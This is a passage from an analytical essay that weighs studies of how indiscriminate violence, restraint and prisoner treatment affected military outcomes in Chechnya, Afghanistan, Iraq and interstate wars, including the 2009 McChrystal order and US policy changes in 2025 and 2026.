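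Souleimanov and Siroky (2016), in *Random or Retributive?*, use ethnographic evidence from Chechen villages between 2001 and 2005 to argue that the type of violence affected where and when fighters retaliated. They distinguish random violence from retributive violence, which punishes a particular community for something its members have done. After retributive violence, avengers attacked in other areas, at least nine months later, to avoid bringing another punishment on their own village. Fighters had no such reason to go elsewhere after random violence, since staying quiet would not protect the village, and they attacked in the same area at least six months later.

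Both delays are much longer than Lyall's 90 days. Souleimanov and Siroky accept that indiscriminate violence reduced attacks in the targeted places at first, but they disagree with Lyall about what came next, partly because they interpret Chechen custom differently. Lyall assumed that local norms demanded immediate revenge, so he read three quiet months as a sign that the shelling had worked. Souleimanov, Siroky and Colombo, in *Blood Revenge in Civil War*, describe revenge as a duty that does not expire. They cite a 25-year-old man in Crete who in 2005 avenged an uncle killed in 1958. A former Chechen insurgent told them that he had to kill his brother's murderer himself, and that it would have meant little to him if a stray bullet had done it.

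Lyall estimated about half an attack fewer per strike, so delayed revenge would cancel the gain if it added one attack for every two strikes at any time after the 90 days. Ethnographic work can show that some men waited and why, but not how many delayed attacks there were, so the long-run effect of the shelling is unknown.

### A wider look at the same war

Toft and Zhukov (2012), in *Denial and punishment in the North Caucasus*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Lyall. They followed 7,584 towns and villages in nine Russian regions from July 2000 to December 2008, using incident reports from Memorial, a Russian human rights group. They compared "punishment", meaning raids, search-and-destroy missions, and artillery and air strikes, with "denial", meaning sealing off a town or village so fighters could not get in or out.

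Punishment made insurgent violence in the next month more than ten times as likely in places that had been quiet the month before, and nearly twice as likely in places that were already violent. A quiet place 100 kilometres by road from the latest violence was about 45% less likely to become violent than one less than a kilometre away. Toft and Zhukov infer from this that isolating places with cordons could contain the insurgency.

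Toft and Zhukov cover far more places than Lyall, but their evidence about cause is weaker. Troops raid a quiet village because they have heard that rebels are there, and those rebels may have been about to attack anyway. Toft and Zhukov adjusted for terrain, population density and distance to military bases, but not for what Russian intelligence officers knew. They also combined shelling with raids, which may have different effects. Lyall's estimate is better for artillery alone. Shelling was only one part of Russia's campaign, though, and its local success does not show that the rest worked.

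### How much repression is enough

Zhukov (2022), in *Repression Works (just not in moderation)*, argues that moderate repression provokes rebellion but extreme repression can end it, which could reconcile such findings. He assumes that civilians in a war mainly want to survive and will support whichever side is safer to support. Each side therefore tries to inflict more harm on the other's supporters. Suppose three in four rebel bullets hit a government supporter, but only one in four government bullets hits a rebel supporter. The government must then fire three times as many bullets to inflict the same harm, and most of them will miss rebel supporters and may hit bystanders.

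The rebels can respond to each escalation until they run short of people and supplies. Beyond that point they can no longer replace their losses, and civilians abandon them even if the government has killed more innocent people. A government that stops before that point has angered and endangered civilians without breaking the rebels.

To test this, Zhukov counted 35,130 acts of government violence and 9,451 acts of rebel violence in Chechnya between 2000 and 2012. He then estimated how many rebel attacks followed in the next month for each level of government violence in a district.

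| Government operations in a district in one month | Estimated rebel attacks in the next month |
|---|---|
| 0 | fewer than 1 |
| 100 | 18 |
| 250 | fewer than 1 |

The security forces averaged 17 operations a month, with a high of 346, so repression had to reach about 15 times its normal level before the rebellion collapsed. An "operation" could be anything from an arrest to an air strike, so the figures are a better measure of how active the security forces were than of how many people they killed.

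Few districts saw such extreme repression, so the right-hand side of the curve is uncertain. The figures in the table come from a formula that can bend only once, and a few extreme months can determine where it turns down. Zhukov also fitted a model that allows a sudden break and estimated the threshold at 187 operations a month. But just below that threshold, the model predicted 297 rebel attacks, although no district had ever recorded more than 64 in a month. The general shape of the curve is therefore more believable than any particular threshold.

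The low number of attacks after months without repression may simply reflect districts that were already peaceful, since security forces do little where there are few rebels. Zhukov weighted the data to make districts and months more comparable, but the amount of violence each district suffered was not randomly assigned.

He found the same rise and fall in 60% to 96% of 71 other countries, depending on the dataset and the model. The thresholds were very high. In one of his models, the typical threshold in countries with few secret police agencies was 11.5 standard deviations above the average month. It was about half as high in countries with many agencies, presumably because the police there knew better whom to arrest.

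Zhukov treats human rights treaties, social norms and rules of engagement as limits on how far a government can escalate. In his model with a sudden break, 40% of the countries that had ratified the main UN treaty on civil and political rights never reached a level of repression that reduced rebellion, compared with 2% of those that had not. This fits the view that ethical constraint can prevent a government from winning. But in his other model the figures were 4% and 3%, so the evidence is fragile. His argument also implies that constraint helps any government that would otherwise escalate but stop short of that level. At 17 operations a month, a Chechen district was still in the range where less government violence went with fewer rebel attacks.

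Zhukov's account does not fit Lyall's result neatly. Artillery hit the average shelled village only about twice in five and a half years, which is hardly extreme, yet attacks fell. Random shelling may affect attacks differently from raids and arrests, or it may have suppressed them for three months and provoked them later, as Souleimanov and Siroky would expect.

### What Russia gained

Judging by Lyall's figures, a ban on random shelling would probably have led to more deaths among Russian soldiers in the months after each strike it prevented, unless commanders had found a better use for their artillery. Lyall acknowledges that he could not compare shelling with an attempt to win the villagers over, because the Russian army never made one.

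The gain did not bring lasting peace to the region. The number of active fighters in Chechnya fell from an estimated 10,000–12,000 at the start of the war to 500–750 in 2005. But Siroky and Dzutsati call the war counterproductive because it hardened the divide between Russians and the peoples of the North Caucasus and spread violence to Dagestan, Ingushetia and other republics. Besides using force, Moscow gave power in Chechnya to former rebels, above all the Kadyrov family, and sent the region large subsidies. Zhukov adds that a government that rules by repression has to keep repressing, and that rebellion returned to Chechnya in the 1990s after two centuries of Russian and Soviet efforts to crush it, including mass deportation.

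Lyall expects the result to hold in other wars, since Chechnya resembled many of them in its poverty, terrain and ethnic conflict. But the Russian government was less typical, since it faced little public opposition to its conduct, and Zhukov describes the rebels as relatively isolated and the government as unusually powerful. Dell and Querubin found that bombing strengthened the insurgents in Vietnam, where the Viet Cong had North Vietnam's support. Terrorizing villagers does not cut off supplies from abroad, although Zhukov's cross-country evidence on this point is weak.

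The Russian army in Chechnya was also poorly disciplined and prone to accidents. Its soldiers sometimes shelled their own side by mistake, and Khankala had the worst road safety record in Chechnya because they drove armoured vehicles while drunk. Lyall found the same fall in attacks whether he looked only at strikes from Khankala or only at those from Shali, so shells fired by drunken crews seem to have worked about as well as shells fired according to doctrine. His study therefore measures how the violence affected the villages and the rebels in them, not whether soldiers fight better when nobody holds them to rules.

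## Afghanistan: the 2009 order to limit fire

The American-led coalition in Afghanistan tried restraint, unlike the Russian army in Chechnya. The United States and its allies had overthrown the Taliban, an Islamist movement, in 2001, and by 2009 they were defending a new Afghan government against a Taliban insurgency. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the new commander of NATO's International Security Assistance Force (ISAF), ordered his troops to limit air strikes, artillery and other heavy fire where they might hit civilians, even if this put them at more risk.

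Felter and Shapiro (2017), in *Limiting Civilian Casualties as Part of a Winning Strategy*, give the fullest account of the order. They think such restraint can help win a counterinsurgency, and Felter, a retired colonel, had led the ISAF team that explained the policy to troops. But they also report the order's drawbacks.

### What the order required

By the spring of 2009 the war was going badly. Attacks on Afghan government infrastructure from January to May were up 156% on the same months of 2008. On 4 May, American aircraft bombed the village of Garani during a long firefight. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Directive on Air Strikes* (2009), at least 26 civilians died. US Central Command, which oversaw the war, investigated and concluded that the strikes had been lawful, but advised that troops facing no direct or imminent threat should treat avoiding civilian casualties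 as a basic part of success.

McChrystal's order demanded more restraint than the law of war did. He had spent years leading the commandos who hunted insurgent leaders in Iraq, so he was not cautious by habit. But he had concluded that the coalition would lose the Afghan population unless it changed how it used force. "We will not win based on the number of Taliban killed," he wrote, rejecting the body count as a measure of success. He accepted that holding fire put soldiers at risk but argued that alienating the population would put them at far greater risk.

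*Directive re-emphasizes protecting Afghan civilians* (Garamone, 2009) describes the order's main provisions. Commanders could approve air strikes on residential compounds only under very limited conditions. If Taliban fighters took cover in a compound, troops could break off the fight and wait them out instead of calling in aircraft. Foreign troops could not enter or fire on a mosque except in self-defence, and Afghan forces were to carry out all searches of homes. Commanders could still protect soldiers who were under attack.

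ISAF called the attitude it wanted *courageous restraint*. A British general, Nick Carter, proposed a medal for soldiers who held their fire, but the idea won little support. McChrystal's reasons were mainly strategic, as the Marines' had been in Vietnam. He later said he had been trying to tell people that only winning mattered.

### Fewer casualties from coalition fire

In the year after the order, civilian casualties caused by American, NATO and Afghan forces fell by 28%, and deaths from air attacks fell by more than a third. Felter and Shapiro also divided civilian casualties by the number of combat incidents, because more fighting normally brings more accidents. ISAF killed or wounded about 4 civilians per 100 incidents before the order and about 2 afterwards. The rate for insurgents stayed at about 15 throughout, so the improvement probably did not come from a general change in where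 or how the two sides fought.

However, the ISAF rate began to fall in late May, some weeks before McChrystal took command. The outcry over Garani may have caused part of the decline by making pilots and officers more careful.

Afghan civilians as a whole did not become safer. A United Nations report cited in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *A Miscarriage of Civilian Protection?* found that more civilians were killed in the first half of 2010 than in the first half of 2009, although deaths from air strikes fell by 64%. Insurgents caused most of the civilian deaths. Felter and Shapiro think the limits on firepower probably contributed to the increase by protecting the Taliban too. The insurgency was already growing before the order, so it is hard to tell how much the limits contributed.

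### What it cost the soldiers

An officer in the Rangers, the Army's elite raiding infantry, told Felter and Shapiro about a raid in which his battalion came under fire from a two-storey compound. One Ranger was badly wounded. The platoon fired grenades, a machine gun and several anti-tank rounds, but the walls were too thick. The soldiers then asked for a missile from the helicopter overhead, but their superiors refused and told them to withdraw. The officer said such missions were the hardest to explain to men who were risking everything.

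A British sergeant in Helmand, one of the most violent provinces, agreed that the coalition had killed too many civilians before, but complained that "we have got people shooting us and we are not allowed to shoot back". Afghan soldiers who depended on American firepower also resented the limits. Another Ranger commander said that his men complied largely out of fear that a mistake would get their whole unit shut down. They had reason to worry, because the Afghan president's investigators sometimes accused troops of massacres that, according to the Americans, had not happened. Obeying out of fear is closer to coercive than to normative discipline, even though the rule protects civilians.

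The order also gave the Taliban a reason to fight from houses, since fighters who knew that foreign troops might walk away from an occupied compound could make themselves safer by entering one. The enemy's knowledge of the rule could therefore work against the army, whereas in the invented surrender example it helped the army.

Restraint sometimes helped troops quickly. In January 2010, a crowd in Garmsir, a district of Helmand, attacked a battalion of Marines with rocks and bricks after a false rumour that Americans had defaced a Koran. Several Marines suffered concussions. Their rules of engagement would have allowed them to respond with more force, but they did not, and the crowd left once people learned that the Taliban had planted the rumour. Over the next months the battalion was among the most successful in the country at finding roadside bombs, largely because local people told the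 Marines where the bombs were. This is only one battalion, though, and Marines patient enough to hold back under attack were probably good at dealing with villagers in other ways too.

### Petraeus's revision

General David Petraeus replaced McChrystal in July 2010, after a magazine quoted McChrystal's staff insulting American politicians. His new order, released in part as ISAF's *Gen. Petraeus updates guidance on use of force* (2010), kept most of the policy, which critics had hoped he would drop. Before any air or artillery strike, the commander had to determine that no civilians were present. If he could not tell, he could fire only under two conditions. These concerned the danger to coalition and Afghan troops, but ISAF kept the details secret.

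Petraeus made two changes in the soldiers' favour. He described protecting the troops and protecting civilians as equal moral imperatives, whereas McChrystal had suggested that the troops' safety might sometimes have to come second. He also forbade lower commanders to add restrictions without his approval. According to The Irish Times' *Petraeus clarifies rules on air strikes*, American officials said that some troops had avoided calling in aircraft even when it would have been appropriate.

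Some of the harm that soldiers blamed on McChrystal's order may therefore have come from officers who applied it more strictly than he wrote it. This doesn't fully excuse the order, because a commander who demands restraint should expect some subordinates to overdo it. An officer who refuses a strike can seldom be blamed for dead civilians.

### Did more coalition soldiers die?

Critics of the order often point to American deaths. The Washington Times (2013) reported that battlefield deaths rose faster than troop numbers in 2009 and 2010, and that some analysts blamed the stricter rules, but it acknowledged that the connection was "difficult to confirm". The coalition was also carrying out more raids, and the Taliban were planting more homemade bombs. These bombs killed more NATO soldiers than anything else, and air strikes during firefights do little to protect soldiers from them.

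Kolenda (2016), in *Civilian Lives and the Fate of Campaigns*, tried to avoid this problem by counting only deaths in ground fights, where troops would have been most likely to call for air support. These deaths per soldier deployed were 7% lower in 2012 than in 2006, before ISAF issued its first order to protect civilians. He concludes that the available evidence does not suggest that protecting Afghans led to more American deaths.

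But comparing 2006 with 2012 leaves out the years when McChrystal's order was in force, and the death rate rose sharply in that period. Kolenda attributes the rise to newly arrived troops fighting their way into Taliban strongholds. He may well be right, but his data cannot separate this from the effect of the order. The rate then fell by 26% from 2010 to 2011, and civilian deaths fell too. Kolenda treats this as evidence that an army can protect civilians and its own troops at the same time. A critic could reply that soldiers became safer once Petraeus had stopped officers from adding restrictions. Kolenda also had a stake in the matter because he had advised McChrystal on these reforms.

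Sewall (2016), in *Chasing Success*, draws on a study of civilian casualties in Afghanistan that she directed for the US military in 2010. She reports that protecting civilians does not always increase the risk to troops and that there are many "win-win solutions". Her claim is about what careful commanders can achieve, so it does not show how the 2009 order affected the number of soldiers killed.

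None of this evidence isolates the order's effect on coalition deaths, and doing so would be difficult. McChrystal's order applied to every unit in the country at once, so there were no units under the old rules for comparison. It also took effect as thousands of extra troops arrived and coalition forces pushed into more dangerous areas. A researcher could compare battalions whose officers interpreted the order strictly with those whose officers did not, but the two groups may have served in different kinds of places.

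### How civilian deaths affected later attacks

Condra, Felter and colleagues (2010) tested McChrystal's reasoning more directly in *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq* by examining whether insurgents attacked more often after the coalition harmed civilians. They tracked each Afghan district in two-week periods, using ISAF records from January 2009 to March 2010 that list 4,077 civilian casualties and nearly 25,000 combat incidents.

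The researchers considered four ways in which such harm could change the number of attacks:

- Relatives and neighbours of the victims might join the insurgents for revenge. Attacks would then rise slowly, because recruits need time to join a unit, and only near the incident.
- News of the deaths might anger people elsewhere too, so attacks would rise slowly over a wider area.
- Villagers might stop giving the coalition information. Attacks would rise within days, since troops would miss raids they could otherwise have made.
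- The same strike might have killed insurgents or destroyed their weapons, which would reduce attacks for a short time.

To estimate the effect, Condra and colleagues compared districts with similar recent violence and a similar ethnic make-up at about the same time of year. They assumed that, among such districts, chance largely determined whether coalition fire hit a civilian. This is fairly plausible, because a district's identity, the month and recent fighting accounted for 63% of the variation in combat incidents but only 3% of the variation in the casualties that ISAF caused. Future casualties caused by ISAF also did not predict present attacks, as they might have if rising violence had been causing the casualties. But aggressive units may both kill more civilians and provoke more attacks in other ways, and the records did not include enough information about the units to rule this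 out.

They found that attacks rose after ISAF killed or wounded civilians. The increase was slow, peaked about 14 weeks later and stayed within the district. It came almost entirely from areas where most people were Pashtun, the ethnic group that dominates the Taliban and whose customs put great weight on revenge. This pattern fits the recruitment of angry relatives and neighbours better than the other explanations. Civilian casualties caused by the insurgents had no clear effect, so the Taliban did not seem to suffer a similar backlash.

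The size of the effect is much less certain. The paper's abstract and conclusion give one extra attack over six weeks for an average incident, in which two civilians were killed or wounded. Its introduction gives six, and Time repeated that figure in *McChrystal's Rules Helped Reduce Attacks, Study Says*. RFE/RL quoted Shapiro as estimating that avoiding ten average incidents in Helmand would prevent six attacks and one American casualty, or 0.6 attacks per incident.

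Even one extra attack per incident would not have decided the war. ISAF caused at most 14% of the recorded casualties, equivalent to about 285 incidents of average size. One extra attack for each would be about 1% of the combat incidents in those 15 months. If the effect had continued at the same rate for six months, the share would still have been only about 5%.

### Why the results for Iraq differ

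Condra and colleagues applied the same method to Iraq, where American-led forces had fought insurgents since 2003, and found no such effect. But in *Who Takes the Blame?*, Condra and Shapiro (2012) found that insurgent attacks in Iraq rose after the coalition killed civilians. The two studies share two researchers, so the difference needs explaining.

Condra and Shapiro studied weekly data from 104 Iraqi districts from 2004 to 2009. The increase in attacks came quickly and lasted two to five weeks. A search for slow changes in two-week data can easily miss such a brief effect. Condra and colleagues mention that the weekly result also appears, though less precisely, in the two-week data when the model designed for it is used. The finding of no slow effect in Iraq therefore does not contradict the finding of a fast one.

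The researchers attribute the difference between the two wars to the different shortages the insurgents faced. Iraq had more coalition troops, and much of the fighting was in cities, where many people could see what the insurgents were doing. A single tip could lead to a raid within days, so the insurgents' main problem was informants. Afghanistan was rural and had fewer troops, who could not act on every tip. The Taliban were limited there by the number of willing fighters.

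A simplified version of their model shows how this works. Let S be the number of attacks the insurgents could carry out if nobody interfered, f the strength of the troops opposing them and i the share of useful information that civilians pass on, with f and i between 0 and 1. Then:

attacks = S × (1 − f × i)

Suppose S is 100, i is 0.5, and f is 0.8 where there are many troops and 0.2 where there are few.

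| Invented figures | Many troops, as in Iraq | Few troops, as in Afghanistan |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks at the start | 60 | 90 |
| Attacks if information falls from 0.5 to 0.4 | 68 (up 8) | 92 (up 2) |
| Attacks if recruits raise S from 100 to 110 | 66 (up 6) | 99 (up 9) |

Where there are more troops, losing informants matters more because the troops could have acted on their tips, and extra insurgent recruits matter less because there are more troops to oppose them.

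Several details of the Iraqi data support the information theory. The effect came from urban districts and was clearest for shootings and roadside bombs, which neighbours can often report in advance. Rocket and mortar attacks moved in the opposite direction. Attacks also fell after insurgents killed civilians, as one would expect if people then gave the coalition more information, although this result was less clear with a second method.

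Condra and Shapiro had no data on tips because these were secret, but later research that Felter and Shapiro summarize provided some. In 2007 and early 2008, a typical incident in which the coalition killed Iraqi civilians led to about 1.6 fewer calls to its tip lines in that province over the following week.

In Iraq, too, the direction of the effect is better established than its size. When Condra and Shapiro matched districts with similar histories, each civilian killed by the coalition predicted 0.16 more attacks per 100,000 people in the next week. For an average district and a typical incident with two deaths, that is about 0.9 more attacks. Their main regression also found an increase, but it was only about a sixtieth as large. The explanation for the difference between Iraq and Afghanistan is reasonable, but it is based on only two wars, which also differed in religion, politics and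 how researchers collected the data.

### From fewer casualties to less fire

These results compare similar fights in which civilians happened to die or happened to survive, so they show what an army would gain by firing just as much but hitting fewer bystanders. They don't measure the effect of McChrystal's order, because an order to hold fire also lets some insurgents escape, who may attack again. Nobody has measured that effect well. The results therefore strongly support precautions that let few insurgents escape, such as better intelligence and clearer warnings at checkpoints, but give weaker support for refusing a strike on a compound full of gunmen.

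Armies can also try to repair the harm afterwards. Lyall, who conducted the Chechen artillery study, examined an American programme that helped Afghan families harmed in the fighting. In *Civilian Casualties, Humanitarian Aid, and Insurgent Violence in Civil Wars* (2019), he found that insurgent attacks fell where people received this help after the coalition had harmed civilians. In *Too Late to Apologize?* (2020), Daniel Silverman reached a similar conclusion about American condolence payments in Iraq.

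This research supports the idea that civilians respond to how an army treats them. But it somewhat weakens the military case for holding fire, because an army that can reduce the anger with aid may suffer less military harm from its mistakes. Compensation does not bring back the dead, so the moral case for restraint remains.

### Hegseth's argument and the changes of 2025 and 2026

Hegseth, who became defense secretary in 2025, thinks rules like McChrystal's helped America lose its recent wars. He served as an infantry officer in Iraq and later in Afghanistan. In his 2024 book, *The War on Warriors*, he argues that American soldiers fight enemies who obey no rules, that lawyers far from the fighting judge decisions made in seconds, and that soldiers who fear prosecution hesitate and die. He recalls telling his platoon in Iraq to ignore a military lawyer's advice about when they could shoot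 an armed man. In a speech to senior officers in September 2025, he promised to "untie the hands of our warfighters".

Soldiers' accounts from Afghanistan support part of this. Some felt they had to choose between their comrades and their careers, and officers did refuse support to men under fire. Felter and Shapiro quote an American officer who said in 2010 that the coalition was "losing the tactical-level fight in the chase for a strategic victory", and who reasonably asked how long this could last.

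Much less evidence supports the larger claim that the rules lost the war. The coalition fought for more than seven years before McChrystal's order, with more freedom to use firepower, and the insurgency grew. In 2017 the United States relaxed its limits on air strikes in Afghanistan, and the Taliban still took the country in 2021. The United States had far fewer troops there by then, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that stricter rules were not the main obstacle to victory.

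Hegseth has since changed American policy. In 2022 the Pentagon started a programme called Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, which called for deeper planning before attacks, including up-to-date maps of where civilians were. Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025. More than a dozen current and former officials told her that the administration had also let lower-ranking commanders authorize lethal force and widened the categories of permitted targets. According to Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, the military has killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts, and the reaction may lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

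Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, adds that the Pentagon scrapped a database of records and developed an AI assistant to speed up the remaining work. Allam and Rose (2026) reported in *US absent as western powers meet on wartime protections for civilians* that the United States sent no delegation to a September 2026 meeting at NATO headquarters on protecting civilians, although it had helped to found the group that met.

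The available figures measure harm to civilians, not military results. The Pentagon acknowledged killing 153 civilians in 2025, not counting strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific (CBS News, *U.S. military operations killed 153 civilians last year, Pentagon says*, 2026). *Hegseth "defunded, impeded" efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (Rose, 2026) reports that members of Congress warned the cuts were endangering American troops. Their warning is plausible, but it is not evidence that more soldiers have died. Hegseth's supporters have no better evidence that the changes made American forces more effective.

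The Afghan and Iraqi research would not settle the matter either, because it concerns troops who patrolled among civilians and needed their help. In 2026 the United States fought Iran largely from the air, so an Iranian family that lost a relative to an American bomb had no American patrol nearby to attack or give information to. Felter and Shapiro themselves think civilian casualties have little effect on who wins a conventional war between states. If the new policy does hurt the United States militarily, it may do so through allies, public opinion or Iran's willingness to make peace, which are harder to measure than the number of roadside bombs.

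### Coercion and bargains with local elites

McChrystal's order followed the approach often called "hearts and minds", which holds that a government wins a counterinsurgency by protecting the population and governing it well, until people prefer the government to the rebels. The political scientist Jacqueline Hazelton rejects this view in *Bullets Not Ballots* (2021). She argues that governments have won by making deals with powerful local people and by using force, including against civilians.

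In her account, the government first gains the cooperation of rival elites, such as warlords, tribal leaders or politicians, by giving them money, positions or a share of power. These elites provide fighters and information. The government then controls civilians, often brutally, to cut the insurgents off from food and recruits, and wears down the weakened insurgents with military attacks. Broad reform and popular gratitude play little part.

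Hazelton deliberately chose wars that others cite as successes for good government. When Britain fought a communist rebellion in Malaya in the 1950s and won, for instance, it forcibly moved about half a million people, mostly ethnic Chinese, into guarded villages and controlled their food. She makes a good case that such victories are poor evidence for the "hearts and minds" view. Her case that brutality causes victory is weaker, because governments have also used brutality in wars they lost, and a study of winners can't show how often it fails.

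Her argument also weakens the case for McChrystal's order less than it may seem to. The order did not depend on Afghans loving the coalition or on the Afghan government becoming honest. If killing a civilian gains the insurgents a recruit or loses the army an informant, sparing civilians has some military value even where elite bargains decide the war. Moving villagers behind a fence, however cruel, physically separates them from the insurgents, which an errant bomb does not.

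Hazelton's case is stronger on what restraint can achieve by itself. Felter and Shapiro concede that even the most careful army will struggle to win support for a government that people consider corrupt or illegitimate, which is how many Afghans saw theirs.

A case from Kolenda's own command in eastern Afghanistan fits both views, because the Americans started the fighting by attacking a powerful man who had been on their side, and a bargain with him ended it. He was a respected local elder, famous for fighting the Soviet army, and had at first welcomed the Americans. A rival then gave them false information about him, and they hunted him until he began an insurrection, which Kolenda's soldiers were fighting in 2007. Kolenda's officers held talks with other elders, and the man stopped fighting about six months after that summer's battles. He eventually made peace with the government.

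## Wars between states: attacks on civilians and treatment of prisoners

The military case for restraint in Vietnam and Afghanistan depended largely on local people, who could join the insurgents or inform on them. Civilians seldom have as much influence when two states fight with regular armies. Cruelty may still harm the army that commits it. Enemy soldiers may fight on because they are afraid to surrender, neutral states may join the other side, and the enemy may take revenge on prisoners or cities.

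### Attacks on civilians

In *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, a study of wars between states from 1816 to 2003, Downes (2006) argues that governments attack enemy civilians mainly out of desperation or to conquer land. In a long war of attrition, a government may starve or bomb civilians in the hope of forcing the enemy to quit while limiting its own losses. Downes's example is the British blockade of Germany in the First World War. A government that wants to annex land may kill or expel the inhabitants because they threaten its army now and could rebel later.

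Attacking civilians to coerce an enemy government works only if that government gives in, and it can let its people suffer for a long time. Driving civilians out doesn't depend on anyone giving in, so it may achieve its aim, however terrible, if the army can hold the land. But by then the army has usually done most of what it needed to do to win, by taking the land.

This makes it hard to judge either kind of attack by its results. Desperate states were already in trouble, so their attacks on civilians tend to look more harmful to their cause than they were. Conquerors can usually reach the enemy's population only by advancing, so their attacks tend to look more useful than they were. A researcher who groups the two together averages two opposite errors.

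A state can attack civilians and still win a war. In the Second World War, Allied bombing killed over 600,000 German civilians, and American bombing killed over 300,000 Japanese civilians in the last five months alone, according to Belanger's *Fear, Hope, and War* (2014). The Allies defeated both countries, but it is less clear whether killing civilians helped them win. The political scientist Robert Pape argued in *Bombing to Win* (1996) that killing civilians with bombs seldom makes a government concede, and that governments give in when they see that their military strategy has failed.

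Other countries may react more strongly to attacks on civilians than the victims' own government does. In May 1915 a German submarine sank the liner *Lusitania* without warning and killed 1,201 civilians, 128 of them American. The United States stayed out of the war for almost two more years, but German attacks on shipping were a major reason it entered. In March 1971 Pakistani troops began massacring Bengalis in East Pakistan. India intervened in December and won in two weeks. India had its own reasons for wanting a weaker Pakistan, so it may have treated the massacres mainly as an opportunity to intervene.

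Rebels in civil wars also try to coerce governments by attacking civilians. In *Do Terrorists Win?* (2015), the political scientist Virginia Page Fortna compared rebel groups that used terrorism with those that did not. She defined terrorism as a campaign of indiscriminate violence against public civilian targets. The groups that used it were less likely to win or to negotiate a settlement, but their wars lasted longer, so terrorism may help a group survive while making it less likely to achieve its aims. Groups may also choose terrorism because they are weak, which would explain part of the difference. Other researchers disagree with Fortna, and *Doing Well by Doing Bad*, from Political Violence at a Glance, presents findings that violence against civilians helps armed groups reach their political or military objectives.

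### Do states that keep the rules win more often?

Belanger tested the general claim on 48 wars between states from 1899 to 1991. He used ratings by the political scientists James Morrow and Hyeran Jo of how well each state followed the law of war in fighting each enemy. The ratings cover nine topics, from prisoners to the bombing of cities. For each topic, Morrow and Jo rated the seriousness (M) and frequency (F) of violations from 1 (none) to 4 (so great that the rule no longer mattered).

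Belanger scored each topic by multiplying the severity of violations by their frequency and squaring the result. Major but occasional violations score (3 × 2)² = 36, major and common ones (3 × 3)² = 81, and total disregard (4 × 4)² = 256. Squaring makes the difference between bad and terrible conduct count for much more than the difference between perfect and good conduct. He then compared each state's score with its enemy's and estimated how the gap affected its chance of winning or drawing, adjusting for 14 other variables, including population, military spending, democracy and the number of allies.

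He repeated the analysis with three other scholars' models of victory and with different measures of conduct and outcome, which gave 12 estimates for each topic. The last two columns below, from his own model, show how much the chance of winning or drawing changes when the gap in conduct improves by the difference between common and occasional major violations.

| Topic | Estimates showing a clear benefit (of 12) | Immediate military result | Final political result |
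|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | 12 | +15 points (±7) | +9 points (±7) |
| Civilians | 9 | +10 points (±10) | +4 points (±9) |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 8 | +17 points (±9) | +10 points (±7) |
| Bombing of cities | 3 | +15 points (±13) | +22 points (±16) |
| Conduct at sea | 1 | +1 point (±5) | −5 points (±17) |

Respect for prisoners has the most consistent link with victory. The results for bombing depend heavily on the statistical model, and one of the 12 estimates suggests that holding back from bombing cities makes victory less likely.

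These figures are weaker evidence than they look. The two world wars supply 92 of the 222 records and 52 of the 77 cases of total disregard for a rule. Germany and Japan committed some of the worst violations in the Second World War and lost to a coalition with far greater resources. Belanger adjusted for resources and allies, but when he left out both world wars, the benefit of a state's own good conduct was no longer distinguishable from zero. Some of his estimates are also too large to believe. One implies that a state whose conduct was well above average relative to its enemy's was 81 percentage points more likely to avoid defeat than a state whose conduct was equally far below average. With so many variables and so few wars, such estimates can easily reflect the accidents of particular wars rather than a general pattern.

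Belanger tested for reverse causation by predicting each side's chance of success from everything except its conduct, then checking whether states with better prospects behaved better. In 120 of 141 models, they behaved neither clearly better nor clearly worse. This somewhat eases the concern, but the predictions mostly use facts from before the fighting. A state that began the war with good prospects and turned to atrocities once it was losing would still count as evidence that atrocities lead to defeat.

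### Why an enemy surrenders

There is good reason to expect rules on the treatment of prisoners to matter more than most other rules. A captured soldier is as lost to the enemy as a dead one, and capturing him is usually safer than killing him in an assault. But, as in the invented example of the surrounded unit, whether he chooses to surrender depends partly on how he expects to be treated.

According to Chilton's *Gaming the Laws of War*, about 4% of the soldiers Germany captured from the Western powers in the Second World War died in its camps, compared with 57% of those it captured from the Soviet Union. Suppose a surrounded soldier cares only about staying alive and thinks he has a 30% chance of dying if he fights on. He should surrender if he expects to be treated like the Western prisoners, but keep fighting if he expects to be treated like the Soviet ones.

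Decent treatment has this effect only if several conditions are met. The captor's soldiers must accept surrenders during battle, when they may have just lost friends. News of how they treat prisoners must reach the other side, and soldiers there must believe it over their own government's propaganda. Those soldiers also need a chance to surrender without their officers shooting them.

Bet On It's *Why Rational Tribalists Should Treat Prisoners Humanely* doubts that a wartime enemy will reciprocate kindness, but still recommends humane treatment of prisoners, even to people who care only about their own side.

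The political scientists Dan Reiter and Allan Stam have suggested that democracies do well in war partly because enemy soldiers expect decent treatment and so surrender to them more readily. According to their book *Democracies at War*, democracies have won about 80% of their wars, mainly because elected leaders avoid wars they might lose and soldiers from democratic societies fight with more initiative. Belanger points out that Reiter and Stam did not test the idea that states win by respecting prisoners.

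Democracies do seem to treat prisoners better than other states do. Geoffrey Wallace found this in *Welcome Guests, or Inescapable Victims?*, using data he collected on prisoner abuse in wars between states since 1898. He also found that states fighting wars of attrition or seeking territory were much more likely to abuse prisoners. In an interview with Rutgers University, Wallace explained that a conqueror has particular reason to fear captured soldiers, because their age and military experience make them likely leaders of a resistance. Former soldiers took leading roles in the Polish Home Army, which resisted the German occupation, and in the Iraqi insurgency after 2003.

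Wallace's findings make it harder to conclude that treating prisoners well helps to win wars. If democracies choose easier wars and also treat prisoners better, good treatment and victory will go together even if no enemy soldier ever surrenders because of it. Abuse will likewise be associated with long, bloody wars that either side might lose. A conqueror who fears resistance also has a reason to kill prisoners, even if he knows that it will make other soldiers fight harder.

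In *Why Do Soldiers Give Up on the Battlefield?* (2012), Ryan Grauer instead traces surrender to self-preservation and the way people think under threat, and asks why soldiers give up more readily at some moments than at others. A captor's reputation cannot fully explain this, because it changes slowly, while a unit may fight hard in the morning and give up in the afternoon. Reputation still matters, though, because a soldier who wants to live has to compare the danger of fighting on with the danger of captivity.

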